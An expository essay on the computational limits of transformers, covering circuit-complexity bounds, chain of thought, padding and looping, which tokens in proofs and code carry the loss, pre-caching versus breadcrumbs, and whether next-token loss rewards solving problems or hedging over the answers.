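Some impossibility results need no unproved assumption. The cup problem is provably outside AC0, so a transformer with a fixed number of layers and bits can't solve it for lists of every length. With log n bits, the problems that have been proved unsolvable in one pass are much harder. For example, no single transformer can decide in one pass who wins from every position of the board game Hex on boards of every size, because that problem provably needs more memory than L allows. But Hex on large boards is also far too hard for a person to solve in an afternoon, so this result doesn't help to show that one pass can't do an author's thinking.

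### What written steps add

The theorem about TC0 covers a single pass. With a chain of thought, the number of tokens the model may write is a resource much like time. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how a transformer's computational power depends on that number. The table combines its results with a tighter limit on short chains from Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey.

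| Written steps for an input of length n | Problems the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
| About n | Every problem that needs a fixed amount of memory and one reading of the input, such as the cups; nothing that needs much more than n² time |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

A short chain adds little because a circuit can try all the possibilities. If a model writes ten tokens and has two choices for each, it can write only 1,024 different chains. A circuit can check them all at once and keep the one in which every token is what the model would have written. When the chain's length is proportional to log n, the number of possible chains is a fixed power of n, so the circuit stays within TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal couldn't identify any concrete reasoning problem that a chain of this length would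 help with.

A chain of about n steps is much more useful, because the model can write down the order of the cups after every instruction. In general, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME(t(n)² + n²)

where CoT(t(n)) is the set of problems some transformer can solve with t(n) written steps, TIME is the set of problems an ordinary computer can solve in the given time, and the right-hand side leaves out logarithmic factors. To prove the left half, they had a transformer imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a long tape. Each written token records one step of the machine: its new state, the symbol it wrote and which way it moved. To find out which symbol is now in front of the machine, the transformer adds up all the moves so far to get the position, finds the last time the machine was there, and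 looks up what it wrote. The construction needs a slightly idealized form of attention and a small change to the normalization.

Li and colleagues reached a similar result by another route. They showed that a transformer with a fixed number of bits of precision can evaluate any Boolean circuit with T gates in T written steps, writing the value of one gate at each step. They also trained small transformers on four tasks. Without written steps, the networks could learn addition with remainders, which is in TC0. They needed a very large number of layers, or failed entirely, when the task was composing permutations (the cup problem), repeatedly squaring a number or evaluating a circuit. With written steps, they learned all four tasks unless they had very few layers.

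In pretraining, only the author's written steps can help in this way. If the author writes the order of the cups after every instruction, each order is easy to predict. But if the author writes only the 1,000 instructions and the final order, the model has to work out that order in one pass.

### Padding and looping

Writing out steps is slow because the model has to finish each token before it can start the next. Filler tokens, also called padding or pause tokens, avoid this delay. They are blanks appended to the question, and the model processes them all at once. This adds columns to the grid but no rows.

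Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) that fixed-depth transformers with a polynomial number of blanks can solve every problem in TC0 and no others. The blanks provide room to try combinations. For example, to determine whether any three of 100 numbers add up to zero, the model can use one blank for each of the 161,700 possible triples, fetch and test the three numbers there, and then check whether any test succeeded. Blanks don't help with the cups problem, because it needs more rounds.

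London and Kanade (2025) proved in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* that transformers using a fixed number of bits for each number can solve every problem in AC0 if they are given a polynomial number of blanks. Without blanks, they can solve only some of those problems. The proof doesn't depend on any unproved assumption. They also proved that blanks can't replace layers, because for any number of layers there are problems that such a transformer can't solve with any polynomial number of blanks, but that a somewhat deeper one can.

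Looping does add rows. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a padded transformer that repeats some of its layers about log n times can solve exactly the problems in TC1, which is defined like TC0 except that the depth may grow like log n. These include the cups problem and determining whether two points in a network are connected. If the number of repetitions may grow like a fixed power of log n, the transformer can solve everything in NC, the class of problems that parallel computers can solve very quickly. But the number of repetitions has to grow with the input. A model that always runs through its layers four times, like Ouro-Thinking, still has fixed depth, so it remains within TC0.

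### How many written steps a task needs

Theorems on chain of thought mostly show that a certain number of steps is enough for a task. Proving that fewer steps would not be enough is harder. One method is to compare running times. A pass over n tokens takes roughly n² time, so if every algorithm for a problem needs time t(n), a chain of thought that solves it must have at least about t(n)/n² tokens. *Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) points out that this method is rarely useful, because hardly anyone has proved that a specific problem in P needs more than linear time.

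Tomlinson and colleagues therefore start from a different limit. They assume that when a model produces a token, only a small amount of information can get from the first part of the text to the rest, wherever you draw the line between the two parts. It consists of a summary of a fixed number of bits and the contents of a fixed number of individual tokens. Under this assumption, they prove that three tasks need a number of reasoning tokens at least proportional to the size of the input:

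- deciding whether a string has more ones than zeros
- deciding whether the last number in a list and two others add up to zero (in arithmetic with remainders)
- deciding whether a path leads from one point in a network to another

The proof relies on two inputs that have different correct answers but get the same answer from the model. An *a*-bit summary has only 2ᵃ possible values, so if there are more than 2ᵃ possible first parts of the input, two of them must have the same summary. Tomlinson and colleagues arrange the inputs so that the few tokens the model attends to are also the same at every step of the chain. The model therefore writes the same chain for both inputs and gets one of them wrong. Following a trail of pointers, where each entry in a list gives the position of the next, needs a shorter chain, whose length grows with the length of the trail and not with the length of the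 list.

These bounds depend entirely on the assumption about information. A single MAJORITY gate can decide whether a string has more ones than zeros, and a transformer with log n bits can do it in one layer by averaging. The task is therefore about as easy as possible in terms of depth, and it is on the list only because the assumption rules out precise averages over a long text. Tomlinson and colleagues have some evidence that the assumption describes real models. The number of reasoning tokens that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 used on the three tasks grew about in proportion to the input, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro used even more, and performance fell substantially when the budget was too small. But a model may write more than it needs to, so the token counts alone don't establish a minimum.

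### From long lists to human text

None of this shows that predicting human text takes more than TC0. These classes describe problems whose inputs can grow without limit, and the differences between them disappear when text length is capped. A circuit could then contain a table with the right answer for every possible text up to that length, and looking up an entry takes constant depth. The table would be too large to be practical, so it is more useful to ask how deep a circuit of practical size has to be.

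Tracking the cups doesn't require a very deep model. Combining 128,000 instructions in pairs takes 17 rounds. If each round took three layers, that would be 51 layers, and Gemma 3 27B has 62. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) proved in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* that a number of layers proportional to log n is enough for every problem of this type, even with ordinary attention and rounded numbers. So a large model probably has enough layers to track the cups in one pass for any list that fits into its context window, even though this is the standard example of a problem that one pass can't solve.

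Repeated squaring looks like a more promising example of a problem that is too deep for one pass. You square a number, take the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, and repeat with the result. Nobody knows how to combine these steps in pairs, so the required depth seems to grow with the number of squarings rather than its logarithm. A 62-layer model that did one squaring per layer could do only 62 squarings, about an hour of work with pencil and paper. But memory can still replace depth. If the divisor is always 1,000, a table of 1,000 entries gives the result of ten squarings at once, and another table of the same size gives the result of a million.

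Such shortcuts can also take a lot of memory. A model that memorizes the combined effect of every possible block of 8 cup instructions needs 256 entries and saves three rounds of pairing. Blocks of 16 save a fourth round but need 65,536 entries, and blocks of 32 save a fifth but need 4.3 billion. A large model has room for many shortcuts of moderate size, and they are well suited to human text because the same theorems and programming patterns recur in it.

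The theorems also concern solving a problem correctly for every input. A language model only needs to do well on the texts people actually write, and in those a puzzle about cups usually ends after five or six moves. The model gets partial credit for giving the correct next word a probability of 60%.

Even when a suitable set of weights exists, gradient descent may not find it. Brösamle and Eckstein give this caveat about their own result, because transformers are known to be hard to train on problems like the cups. Li and colleagues' networks were also hard to train without written steps. A problem in TC0 can also need more layers than a given model has.

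The theorems show that training a model to predict text can't always make it predict well. If a text gives the result of a long enough serial calculation but leaves out the steps, training will keep penalizing a fixed-depth model on that token, however long it continues, unless the model has memorized the result or found a shortcut.

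## Which tokens in a proof or a program are hard to predict?

Even in a proof that took all day to find, a model can predict most tokens without redoing the author's unwritten thinking. These tokens complete a word, close a bracket, repeat a name or finish a step the author has just begun. Most of the loss falls on a minority of tokens, and many of those are hard to predict for reasons unrelated to how long the author thought.

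### How predictable code and formal proofs are

*On the Naturalness of Software* (Hindle, Barr and colleagues, 2012) compared the predictability of Java programs and English using n-gram models, which predict a token by counting what followed the same few preceding tokens in other text. Such a model can't reason, but given `for(i=0;i<10`, it will suggest `;i++){`, because programmers nearly always continue that way. Its loss on English levelled off at just under 8 bits per token (one bit is 0.69 nats), about the uncertainty of an even choice among 256 tokens. On ten Java projects the loss was far lower, in some cases under 2 bits, or an even choice among four.

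Java's strict grammar explains only part of this. When Hindle and colleagues trained a model on one project, its loss was always higher on other projects than on held-back parts of the same project. Each project has its own names and coding habits, which its programmers keep repeating.

Formal proofs are similar. *On the Naturalness of Proofs* (Hellendoorn, Devanbu and Alipour, 2018) tested n-gram models on human-written proofs from 17 projects in Coq, a program that checks mathematical arguments. A plain n-gram model had a loss of 3.52 bits per token. Giving extra weight to sequences from earlier in the same file lowered the loss to 2.28 bits, and the model's first guess was then right 70.2% of the time. Much of a formal proof therefore repeats what its author wrote a little earlier.

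A model can lower its average loss without getting better at the hard tokens. Hellendoorn and colleagues also trained a small neural network, which had a lower loss than the plain n-gram model (3.03 bits) but guessed right only slightly more often (56.6% against 55.7%). They suspected that it had mostly become more confident about tokens that were already easy. According to earlier research cited in *Combining Code Embedding with Static Analysis for Function-Call Completion* (2020), the names of variables and functions account for most of the uncertainty in code, and the many brackets and semicolons make it look more predictable than it is.

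### Loss on human-written text

In *Rho-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) followed the loss on individual tokens during training. They trained TinyLlama, a model with about a billion parameters, on another 15 billion tokens of mathematical web pages. After every billion tokens, they measured its loss on about 320,000 tokens from pages they had held back.

| Loss over the extra training | Share of tokens |
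|---|---|
| Low throughout | 51% |
| Fell from high to low | 26% |
| Rose from low to high | 12% |
| High throughout | 11% |

Lin and colleagues think the last group is probably hard because nothing earlier in the text determines what comes next. The tokens in the 26% group matter more for the argument about compressed thought, because the model learned to predict each one in a single pass. Some of what it learned must be the vocabulary and formatting of mathematical web pages, but some may be mathematics.

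To tell tokens that are merely hard from tokens that a model could still learn, Lin and colleagues trained a reference model of the same size on a small, carefully chosen set of mathematical texts. They then calculated the excess loss of each token:

excess loss = loss of the model in training − loss of the reference model

A random serial number has a high loss under both the reference model and the model in training, so its excess loss is close to zero. A step that only the reference model has learned to predict has a high excess loss. When Lin and colleagues trained TinyLlama on only the 60% of tokens with the highest excess loss, it averaged 38.1% on nine maths tests, compared with 21.6% after ordinary training on the same pages. Part of the gain probably comes from the reference texts, which included maths data written by GPT models and may have resembled the tests. The reference model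 has no more layers than the model in training, so the method favours tokens that a model can learn to predict in one pass.

Hard tokens stand out more from their neighbours in code than in English. *Hot or Cold?* (2023) compares the loss of CodeGen, a model for writing programs, on code and on English descriptions of code. English has more tokens with a large loss, since there are usually several good ways to word a sentence. In code, grammar determines many of the tokens, and the loss jumps at isolated ones.

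The loss can jump simply because a token is rare. *Perplexed* (2024) lists the ten tokens that a code model predicted worst, and nine of them occurred only once in the test data. Across all tokens, rarer ones tended to have a higher loss, with a rank correlation of −0.32 between frequency and loss. If a model gives an arbitrary file name and an inspired lemma each a probability of 1%, both add the same amount to the loss.

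### Forks in text that models write

Most recent studies measure the entropy of a model's predictions on text that the model itself wrote. The entropy at position t is

Hₜ = −Σ pₜ(v) ln pₜ(v)

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. This is the average loss the model would have if the next token really came from its own probabilities. When a model generates text by sampling from those probabilities, entropy and loss therefore agree on average. On human text they can come apart, because a model that is confident and wrong has a low entropy and a high loss.

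Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, had Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model from Alibaba, write out solutions to problems from AIME, an American maths competition. They measured the entropy of more than a million tokens. The entropy was below 0.01 at 50.64% of them, which means the model put over 99.8% of the probability on a single token. Only 20% had an entropy above 0.672, close to the 0.693 of a coin flip between two tokens. Words that open a new step, such as "suppose", "since", "however" and "wait", had the highest average entropy, while word endings and pieces of formulas had the lowest.

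Wang and colleagues call the uncertain minority forking tokens, because the reasoning can go several ways from there. They belong to a broader group, decision tokens, which are hard to predict because they commit the text to one of several possible next steps. To test whether the forks matter, Wang and colleagues changed how randomly the model chose its tokens, either only at the forks or only elsewhere. Reducing randomness at the forks hurt the model's scores much more than reducing it elsewhere. Extra randomness outside the forks could turn the text into nonsense.

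They also trained models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and gets a reward for correct answers. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 11 points higher on AIME 2025 when trained on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy than when trained on all of them. Training on only the other 80% made performance much worse. Reinforcement learning hardly changed where the forks were. In a 14-billion-parameter model, about 87% of the most uncertain positions after training were also among the most uncertain for the pretrained model.

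The imbalance is greater in hardware code. In *EARL*, Shi and Gao (2025) studied a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that they had trained further on Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Of more than 210,000 tokens the model generated, over 80% had an entropy below 0.15, and a small minority were above 0.6. Entropy was high at words such as `if`, `always` and `posedge`, which determine when and under what conditions a circuit acts. It was close to zero at port lists and closing words such as `endmodule`.

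In Python programs written by a model, names are a bigger source of uncertainty than keywords. *Who Wrote this Code?* (2023) reports that names make up a growing share of the tokens above an entropy threshold as that threshold rises, from 26% to 63%. The share of keywords, which usually control the order in which a program does things, grows only from 12% to 20%. Choosing a name can be an important decision, as when it selects the function to call, but it makes no difference to the program whether a list is called `items` or `values`.

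So high entropy only marks places where a decision could be. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside*, prove this as an inequality:

I(token; outcome | text so far) ≤ Hₜ

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much you learn about one thing from another, and the outcome is whether the model's final answer earns the reward. On average, you can learn almost nothing about the outcome from a token with an entropy of 0.01, but you might learn a lot or nothing from one with an entropy of 2.

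Figures from model-written text may also make human text look easier to predict than it is. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) compares code written by people with code written by three language models. After the researchers replaced all names with placeholders, an n-gram model's loss was about 0.95 bits per token on human Python, against 0.75 to 0.82 on the language models' Python. N-gram models trained on the language models' code predicted human code poorly. In Python, their uncertainty was about equal to that of an even choice among 88 tokens.

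The forks are probably different in a finished text. Qwen3's solutions contain words like "wait" because the model was still working on the problem. An author removes most such changes of direction before publication. A search that would fill pages of a chain of thought, with a small decision every few words, may appear in the published proof only as the name of the lemma that worked.

### The finished text as scratch paper

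The unevenness of the loss supports the main reply to the argument that prediction compresses hours of thought. With teacher forcing, a model sees each of the author's results immediately after trying to predict it. Suppose a mathematician spends an afternoon looking for a lemma and then takes a page to apply it. The model may have a high loss on the lemma, but the lemma is then part of its input, and each line of the page is a small step from the lines above. A written proof therefore gives the model intermediate results to work from, much as a chain of thought does.

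Hidden work still matters where a text uses a result it hasn't shown yet. One example is a lemma that the author introduces without saying why. Another is a proof that opens with "let δ = ε/7" because three error terms further down are at most δ, 2δ and 4δ. The author filled in the 7 after working out the error terms, but the model has to predict it before seeing them.

Programs contain similar choices. In a binary search, which finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range, the programmer can set the upper end of the range to `len(a)` or to `len(a) - 1`. Either works if the loop condition and the updates match it. The programmer may have mixed the two conventions at first and spent an hour finding the bug, but the finished program may differ from the buggy one only by a missing `- 1`. Once the model has read the line that sets the upper end, the matching loop condition and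 updates are much easier to predict.

Editing tends to create more hard-to-predict tokens, because authors like to put results before reasons. An abstract comes first even if the author wrote it last, and a theorem comes before its proof. The author's working notes would be more useful to a model, because in them the steps come before the result and the model can use them to predict it.

The reply greatly reduces the number of tokens at which prediction requires compressed thinking, but it doesn't make those tokens any easier. A low loss on a token also doesn't mean that predicting it takes little computation. A model that can multiply 17 by 24 in one pass has a low loss on "408", but it still has to do the multiplication. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the entropy of a model's predictions with how widely its attention was spread over the preceding text.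 Over 97,995 tokens the correlation was only −0.19, and for some predictable tokens the model drew on evidence from many places. If a model has already learned to compress some of an author's thinking, the tokens that depend on that thinking will be among those with a low loss.

### One sentence of a proof, token by token

Hellendoorn and colleagues reproduce a short proof from the Coq manual that the square root of 2 is irrational. Halfway through, the numbers 3q − 2p and 3p − 4q appear without any explanation. In ordinary notation, the argument goes like this:

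> Suppose positive whole numbers p and q satisfy p² = 2q², and choose them so that q is as small as possible. Let r = 3q − 2p and s = 3p − 4q. Both are positive, and s² − 2r² = p² − 2q² = 0, so s² = 2r². But r < q, which contradicts the choice of q.

The table goes through the second sentence, treating each symbol as a token. The probabilities are invented for illustration.

| Token | What it depends on | Illustrative probability | Loss (nats) |
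|---|---|---|---|
| Let | Look-ahead: the author is about to construct a smaller pair, and doesn't argue from even and odd numbers | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| r | Arbitrary name | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| = | Syntax | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 3 | Look-ahead: the choice makes sense only because of the lines below | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| q | Look-ahead: 3p could also start a suitable number | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| − | On the page: r has to be smaller than q | 0.90 | 0.11 |
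| 2 | Short calculation: no other whole number puts r between 0 and q | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| p | On the page: the other variable | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| and | On the page: a smaller pair needs a second number | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| s | On the page: the letter after r | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| = | Syntax | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 3 | Short calculation from r | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| p | Short calculation from r | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| − | Short calculation from r | 0.95 | 0.05 |
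| 4 | Short calculation from r | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| q | Short calculation from r | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| . | Syntax | 0.90 | 0.11 |

With these numbers, "Let", "r" and the first "3" account for two thirds of the sentence's loss, although choosing "r" took no thought.

The definition of s is much easier to predict than that of r, though it looks just as mysterious. The new pair has to satisfy s² = 2r², so s must be √2 times r. Since p² = 2q², √2 times q is p, and √2 times p is 2q. Multiplying 3q − 2p by √2 therefore gives 3p − 4q. A model needs r to do this calculation, but r already appears in the text by then. The rest of the proof is similarly easy to predict. Multiplying out the brackets gives s² − 2r² = p² − 2q², and the zero and the contradiction both come from the first sentence. The first sentence does require some looking ahead, because there is no point in making q as small as possible unless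 you expect to find something smaller.

Solving the problem wouldn't fully reveal r either. The proof needs r to be a positive number smaller than q, made by adding and subtracting whole multiples of p and q, and infinitely many numbers qualify. The simplest is p − q, which goes with s = 2q − p. A model that had worked this out could rule out nearly everything else, but would still have to divide its probability among p − q, 3q − 2p and the other possibilities.

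### Do models prepare for later tokens?

In principle, a model could do part of the search for a smaller pair while it reads "as small as possible" and look up the result when it gets to the "3".

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two ways earlier computation can help later predictions. In pre-caching, the network computes something at one token because it will help predict later tokens, even though it doesn't help predict the next one. With breadcrumbs, the network computes only what it needs to predict the next token, and this happens to help with later tokens too.

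Ordinary training can produce both. Write θᵢ for the copy of the network's weights that works at position i, and ℓⱼ for the loss on the prediction made at position j. The adjustment to the weights then depends on

Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ

The terms with j = i improve the prediction at the current position. Those with j > i change what the network does at position i to improve later predictions, so they reward pre-caching. Wu and colleagues removed the j > i terms and called the result myopic training. A myopic model can still look up its earlier results, but training doesn't reward it for preparing them for later use.

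They first tried this on an artificial task that almost requires preparation. A two-layer network reads a series of random numbers. At most positions it only has to repeat the current number x, but at some it has to add up sin(10x) for the ten numbers before it. One layer isn't enough to calculate ten sines and add them, so the network does best if it calculates one sine at every position in case the sine is needed later. When 30% of positions required the sum, the ordinary model's error was 0.003, compared with 1.03 for the myopic model and 1.26 for one that always answers zero. The ordinary model learned to prepare even when only 1% of positions required the sum, though about 90% of the sines were then never used.

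The difference was much smaller on English text. Wu and colleagues trained networks with the design of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, on passages of 64 tokens. The loss was 3.28 nats with ordinary training, 3.40 with myopic training, and 5.33 for a version that could see only the current token. The myopic model therefore got 94% of the benefit of earlier text without being trained to prepare for later tokens. In another test, they gave a new model the ordinary model's earlier results and trained it only on its current predictions. Its loss was 3.26, so preparing for later tokens raised the ordinary model's loss on current predictions by only about 0.02 nats.

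Wu and colleagues found that the difference between ordinary and myopic training grew with model size in Pythia, a family of open models. The largest model they tested has 2.8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so pre-caching may be considerably more important in today's leading models.

A later test found a much bigger difference in a tiny model. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) reports a loss of 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training on simple children's stories. Its method blocks more of the training signal than Wu and colleagues' does, including the part that teaches the network to store information for later lookup. This may partly explain why the difference is bigger.

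Even a large effect needn't mean that the model is planning. In one of Rofin and colleagues' artificial tasks, the model has to identify the token that most often followed the letter A. A two-layer network can do this by marking every token that comes right after an A, then counting the marked tokens. The marks don't help predict the next token at the positions where they are made, so they count as pre-caching, and the myopic models never learned the task. But marking tokens is simple and doesn't require the model to anticipate what the author will write.

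Rofin and colleagues point out a third way useless-looking computation can arise, which they call circuit sharing. A network uses the same weights at every position, so a calculation that helps at some positions also runs at others where it doesn't help.

Rofin and colleagues then examined Google's Gemma 2 2B by removing individual features, which are directions in the network's internal numbers that often correspond to something recognizable in the text. For each feature, they compared the effect on the next prediction with the effect on all later ones. Features with an unusually strong effect on either were more likely to concern code or other formal text. When they strengthened features that mostly affected later predictions, the model produced more code and punctuation. They think formal text needs this kind of preparation because a model has to keep track of its structure, as in parsing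 a program.

The same features were less useful than others for predicting tokens up to five places ahead. Rofin and colleagues take this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs, the hypothesis that a model's internal results contain information about upcoming tokens mainly because nearby predictions need similar information.

Other tasks do seem to make models plan. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes small models that learned either to continue strings from an artificial grammar or to find a path through a network of points. On the grammar, the computation before the first output token contained information mostly about the next few tokens. On the path-finding tasks, it also contained a lot of information about much later tokens. The first step of a path is right only if the rest of the route exists, just as 3q − 2p is a good choice only if the rest of the proof works.

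## Does the training loss reward solving a problem or hedging over the answers?

A model that can't work out which lemma comes next can still lower its loss by hedging, which means dividing its probability among the few lemmas that would make sense there. Calculating the loss for each approach shows how much more the model gains by solving the problem.

### What solving is worth

Suppose four next steps look equally plausible from the text so far, but only one works. A model that hedges gives each a probability of 25%, so its loss is ln 4, or 1.386 nats, whichever step the author took. A model that solves the problem and puts all its probability on the step that works has a loss of 0 if the author took that step.

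A more realistic solver is sometimes wrong. If a calculation inside the network finds the right step 70% of the time, the model does best to give its pick a probability of 70% and the other three 10% each. The average loss is then

−0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.1 = 0.940

This saves 0.446 nats compared with hedging. The table gives the same calculation for other success rates.

| How often the solver is right | Average loss (nats) | Saving over hedging |
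|---|---|---|
| 25% (chance) | 1.386 | 0 |
| 40% | 1.332 | 0.054 |
| 70% | 0.940 | 0.446 |
| 90% | 0.435 | 0.951 |
| 100% | 0 | 1.386 |

Early gains in accuracy lower the loss very little. Raising accuracy from 25% to 40% lowers it by 0.054 nats, while raising accuracy from 90% to 100% lowers it by eight times as much. A solver also helps only if the model's confidence in its answers roughly matches how often they are right. If the model gave its pick 97% and the others 1% each, but the pick was right only 70% of the time, its average loss would be 1.403 nats, slightly worse than if it gave each answer 25%.

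A model can also get a loss of 0.940 without solving anything. If authors take one of the four steps 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, a model that has learned only these frequencies gets the same loss as the 70% solver. So you can't tell from a low loss at such a token whether the model solved the problem.

Most of the reduction in loss usually comes before the model solves the problem. For example, a model that starts with 1,000 equally likely candidates has a loss of 6.908 nats. Narrowing them to four equally likely candidates lowers the loss by 5.522 nats, and picking the right one removes the remaining 1.386.

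### A small but steady incentive

Decision tokens of this kind are a minority. If one token in 500 is a four-way choice, solving all of them perfectly lowers the average loss by 1.386 / 500, or 0.0028 nats per token. The 70% solver lowers it by 0.0009. A model could get the same 0.0028 reduction by raising the probability of the right token from 50% to 51.4% at one token in ten, for instance by guessing variable names slightly better.

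But gradient descent can make the model better at both names and lemmas in the same step, because each update sums the gradients from every token in the batch. If one token in 500 is a four-way choice, a training run of 10 trillion tokens contains 20 billion of them. The gradient towards solving these choices can still have no effect, either because using the same capacity for something else reduces the loss more, or because the choices have so little in common that their gradients point in different directions.

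The incentive also becomes relatively more important as training goes on. If a model could still save 0.3 nats per token through better vocabulary, facts and formatting, the four-way choices account for about 1% of what it has left to gain. When only 0.01 nats of those savings remain, the choices account for 22%. This is a reason to expect compressed thinking to appear late in training and in the strongest models, if it appears at all.

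### Fixed answers that a model can't work out

A good predictor may hedge even when only one answer is possible. For example, the billionth prime number is 2280176348 followed by one more digit. (This example assumes that each digit is a separate token and that the model hasn't memorized the number.) Every prime above 5 ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9, and the four endings are about equally common. A model that knows only this should give each ending a probability of 25%, for a loss of 1.386 nats.

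A model can improve its forecast by adding up the ten digits. They sum to 41, so a last digit of 1 or 7 would make the whole number divisible by 3. That leaves 3 and 9, and giving each a probability of one half lowers the loss to ln 2, or 0.693. A model that also computed that 22801763483 is 23 times 991381021 could rule out 3 and assign all its probability to 9, which would lower the loss to 0.

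The answer was the same throughout. The 25%, the 50% and the 100% were each the best forecast for a predictor that could do a certain amount of work. Both of the first two forecasts are calibrated, which means that over many such cases, things to which the model gives 25% happen about 25% of the time. A calibrated mixture is therefore what you should expect from a well-trained model whenever the remaining work doesn't fit into a forward pass. (Some uncertainty comes from the outside world, such as the result of an experiment, and no amount of calculation removes it.)

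### Information for readers with limited computation

In Claude Shannon's information theory, the first ten digits and the fact that this is the billionth prime contain all the information about the last digit, because they determine it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) proposed a version for predictors with limited abilities in *A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints*. They start with a set V of predictors, such as all networks of a certain size, and define

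H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average log loss that any predictor in V achieves on Y when it sees X

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | nothing) − H_V(Y | X)

The second quantity, V-information, is how much X helps the best predictor in the set V. In the example with four next steps, the text has 1.386 nats of V-information about the right step if V includes a perfect solver. It has 0.446 nats if the best solver in V is right 70% of the time, and none if no predictor in V beats chance.

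Processing a message can't increase its Shannon information, but it can increase its V-information, which counts only what a particular reader can use. An encrypted letter is useless to someone who can't break the code, and decrypting it makes its contents usable without adding any facts. An author who writes out an intermediate result does something similar for a language model. The result already followed from the earlier lines, but writing it out lets the model use it.

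Epiplexity measures how much a limited predictor can learn from data. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. They use the fact that any predictor can compress text, with a file size equal to its total loss in bits. Among all prediction programs P that run within a time limit, they look for the one that minimizes

length of P + average loss of P on the data

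with both terms in bits. The length of the winning program is the data's epiplexity, and its loss is the time-bounded entropy, the part that looks random to anyone with that much time. Take the output of a good pseudorandom number generator, a short program that turns a small secret seed into a long stream of digits. Without enough time to recover the seed, no program can predict the stream better than chance. The time-bounded entropy is therefore as high as it could be, and the epiplexity is close to zero because there is nothing to learn.

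The formula suggests when compressing an author's thinking is worthwhile. The 70% solver saves 0.446 nats, or 0.64 bits, each time it runs. A trick that saves this much on only 1,000 tokens in the whole training set saves 643 bits in total, so it has to add less than about 80 bytes to what the network already contains. A trick that works for a billion tokens can add up to about 80 megabytes. Gradient descent doesn't actually minimize this sum, but the calculation makes it plausible that models learn general methods that many authors use, but not the insight behind a single unusual proof.

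Finzi and colleagues also trained models on chess games written in two orders. A model given the moves first could find the final board by applying them in turn, while a model given the board first had to infer the moves. The board-first order had a higher loss but also a higher epiplexity, and models trained on it became better at judging chess positions. Texts that give a result before its reasons may similarly be harder to predict and teach a model more.

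An older idea, logical depth, comes closest to the intuition that a finished text contains hours of work. The physicist Charles Bennett defined it in *Logical Depth and Physical Complexity* (1988). In simplified form, the depth of a text x is

D_s(x) = the running time of the fastest program that outputs x and is at most s bits longer than the shortest such program

Bennett's example is a table of the positions of the moon and planets for every day of a century. The equations of motion and the starting positions contain the same information, but the table saves its owner from calculating the positions. The table is deep because every short program that produces it takes a long time to run. A record of coin tosses is shallow because no program that produces it is much shorter than one that contains the tosses and prints them.

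The allowance of s bits greatly affects whether a proof counts as deep. Suppose the shortest program for a proof tries out four possible lemmas, and testing each takes an hour. A program that includes the number of the right lemma is only about two bits longer and skips the search. So unless s is very small, the proof isn't deep, however long its author searched. Similarly, a model that hedges equally over the four lemmas skips the four hours of work for a loss of ln 4 nats, which is exactly two bits, and then reads the right lemma in the text.

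### When training settles for the hedge

All these definitions refer to the best predictor that exists within some limit. Gradient descent may never find that predictor, even on a problem that a small network can solve.

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) gave the best-known example in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*. Their task uses a star-shaped map, with several paths leading out from a central point. The model gets a shuffled list of all the connections, the centre, and the end of one path, and must write out the path between those two points. This is easy if you start at the end and work backward, because every point on a path has only one predecessor.

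Transformers trained in the usual way on the correct paths picked the right path no more often than chance, which was half the time with two paths and a fifth of the time with five. The likely reason is teacher forcing, which shows the model the correct earlier points during training. To predict the third point, the model only has to look up which connection leads on from the second. It soon learns to do this, and the loss on every later point falls close to zero. Only the first step still requires finding the whole path, and there the model hedges by giving each path equal probability, for a loss of ln 5 with five paths. Bachmann and Nagarajan got nearly perfect accuracy by having the model write the path backward, so that every step was a simple lookup. In some cases they also succeeded by hiding the correct earlier points during training, so that the model could not rely on them to look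 up the next one.

The author's intermediate results therefore remove the easier exercises from which a model might have learned to look ahead. A model that had to predict the last few points without seeing the ones before them could have learned to search one step further at a time.

Arvid Frydenlund showed in two later papers that the failure isn't inherent in next-token prediction. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) proves that transformers can represent a solution, and reports that they learn the task better from several examples of the same map with different destinations. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) presents several ways to train ordinary left-to-right models to solve it. Frydenlund attributes much of the difficulty to how minimal the task is, since it involves a single choice that doesn't break down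 into smaller problems a model could learn first.

In *Deep Sequence Models Tend to Memorize Geometrically* (2025), Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues had a network memorize one large map in its weights, instead of giving it a new map in each question. The network then chose the right first step even for destinations whose paths it hadn't practised, apparently because it had stored the points in an arrangement that reflected which ones were related. Mathematicians reuse the same definitions and theorems, so choosing a lemma may resemble this version of the task more than the original.

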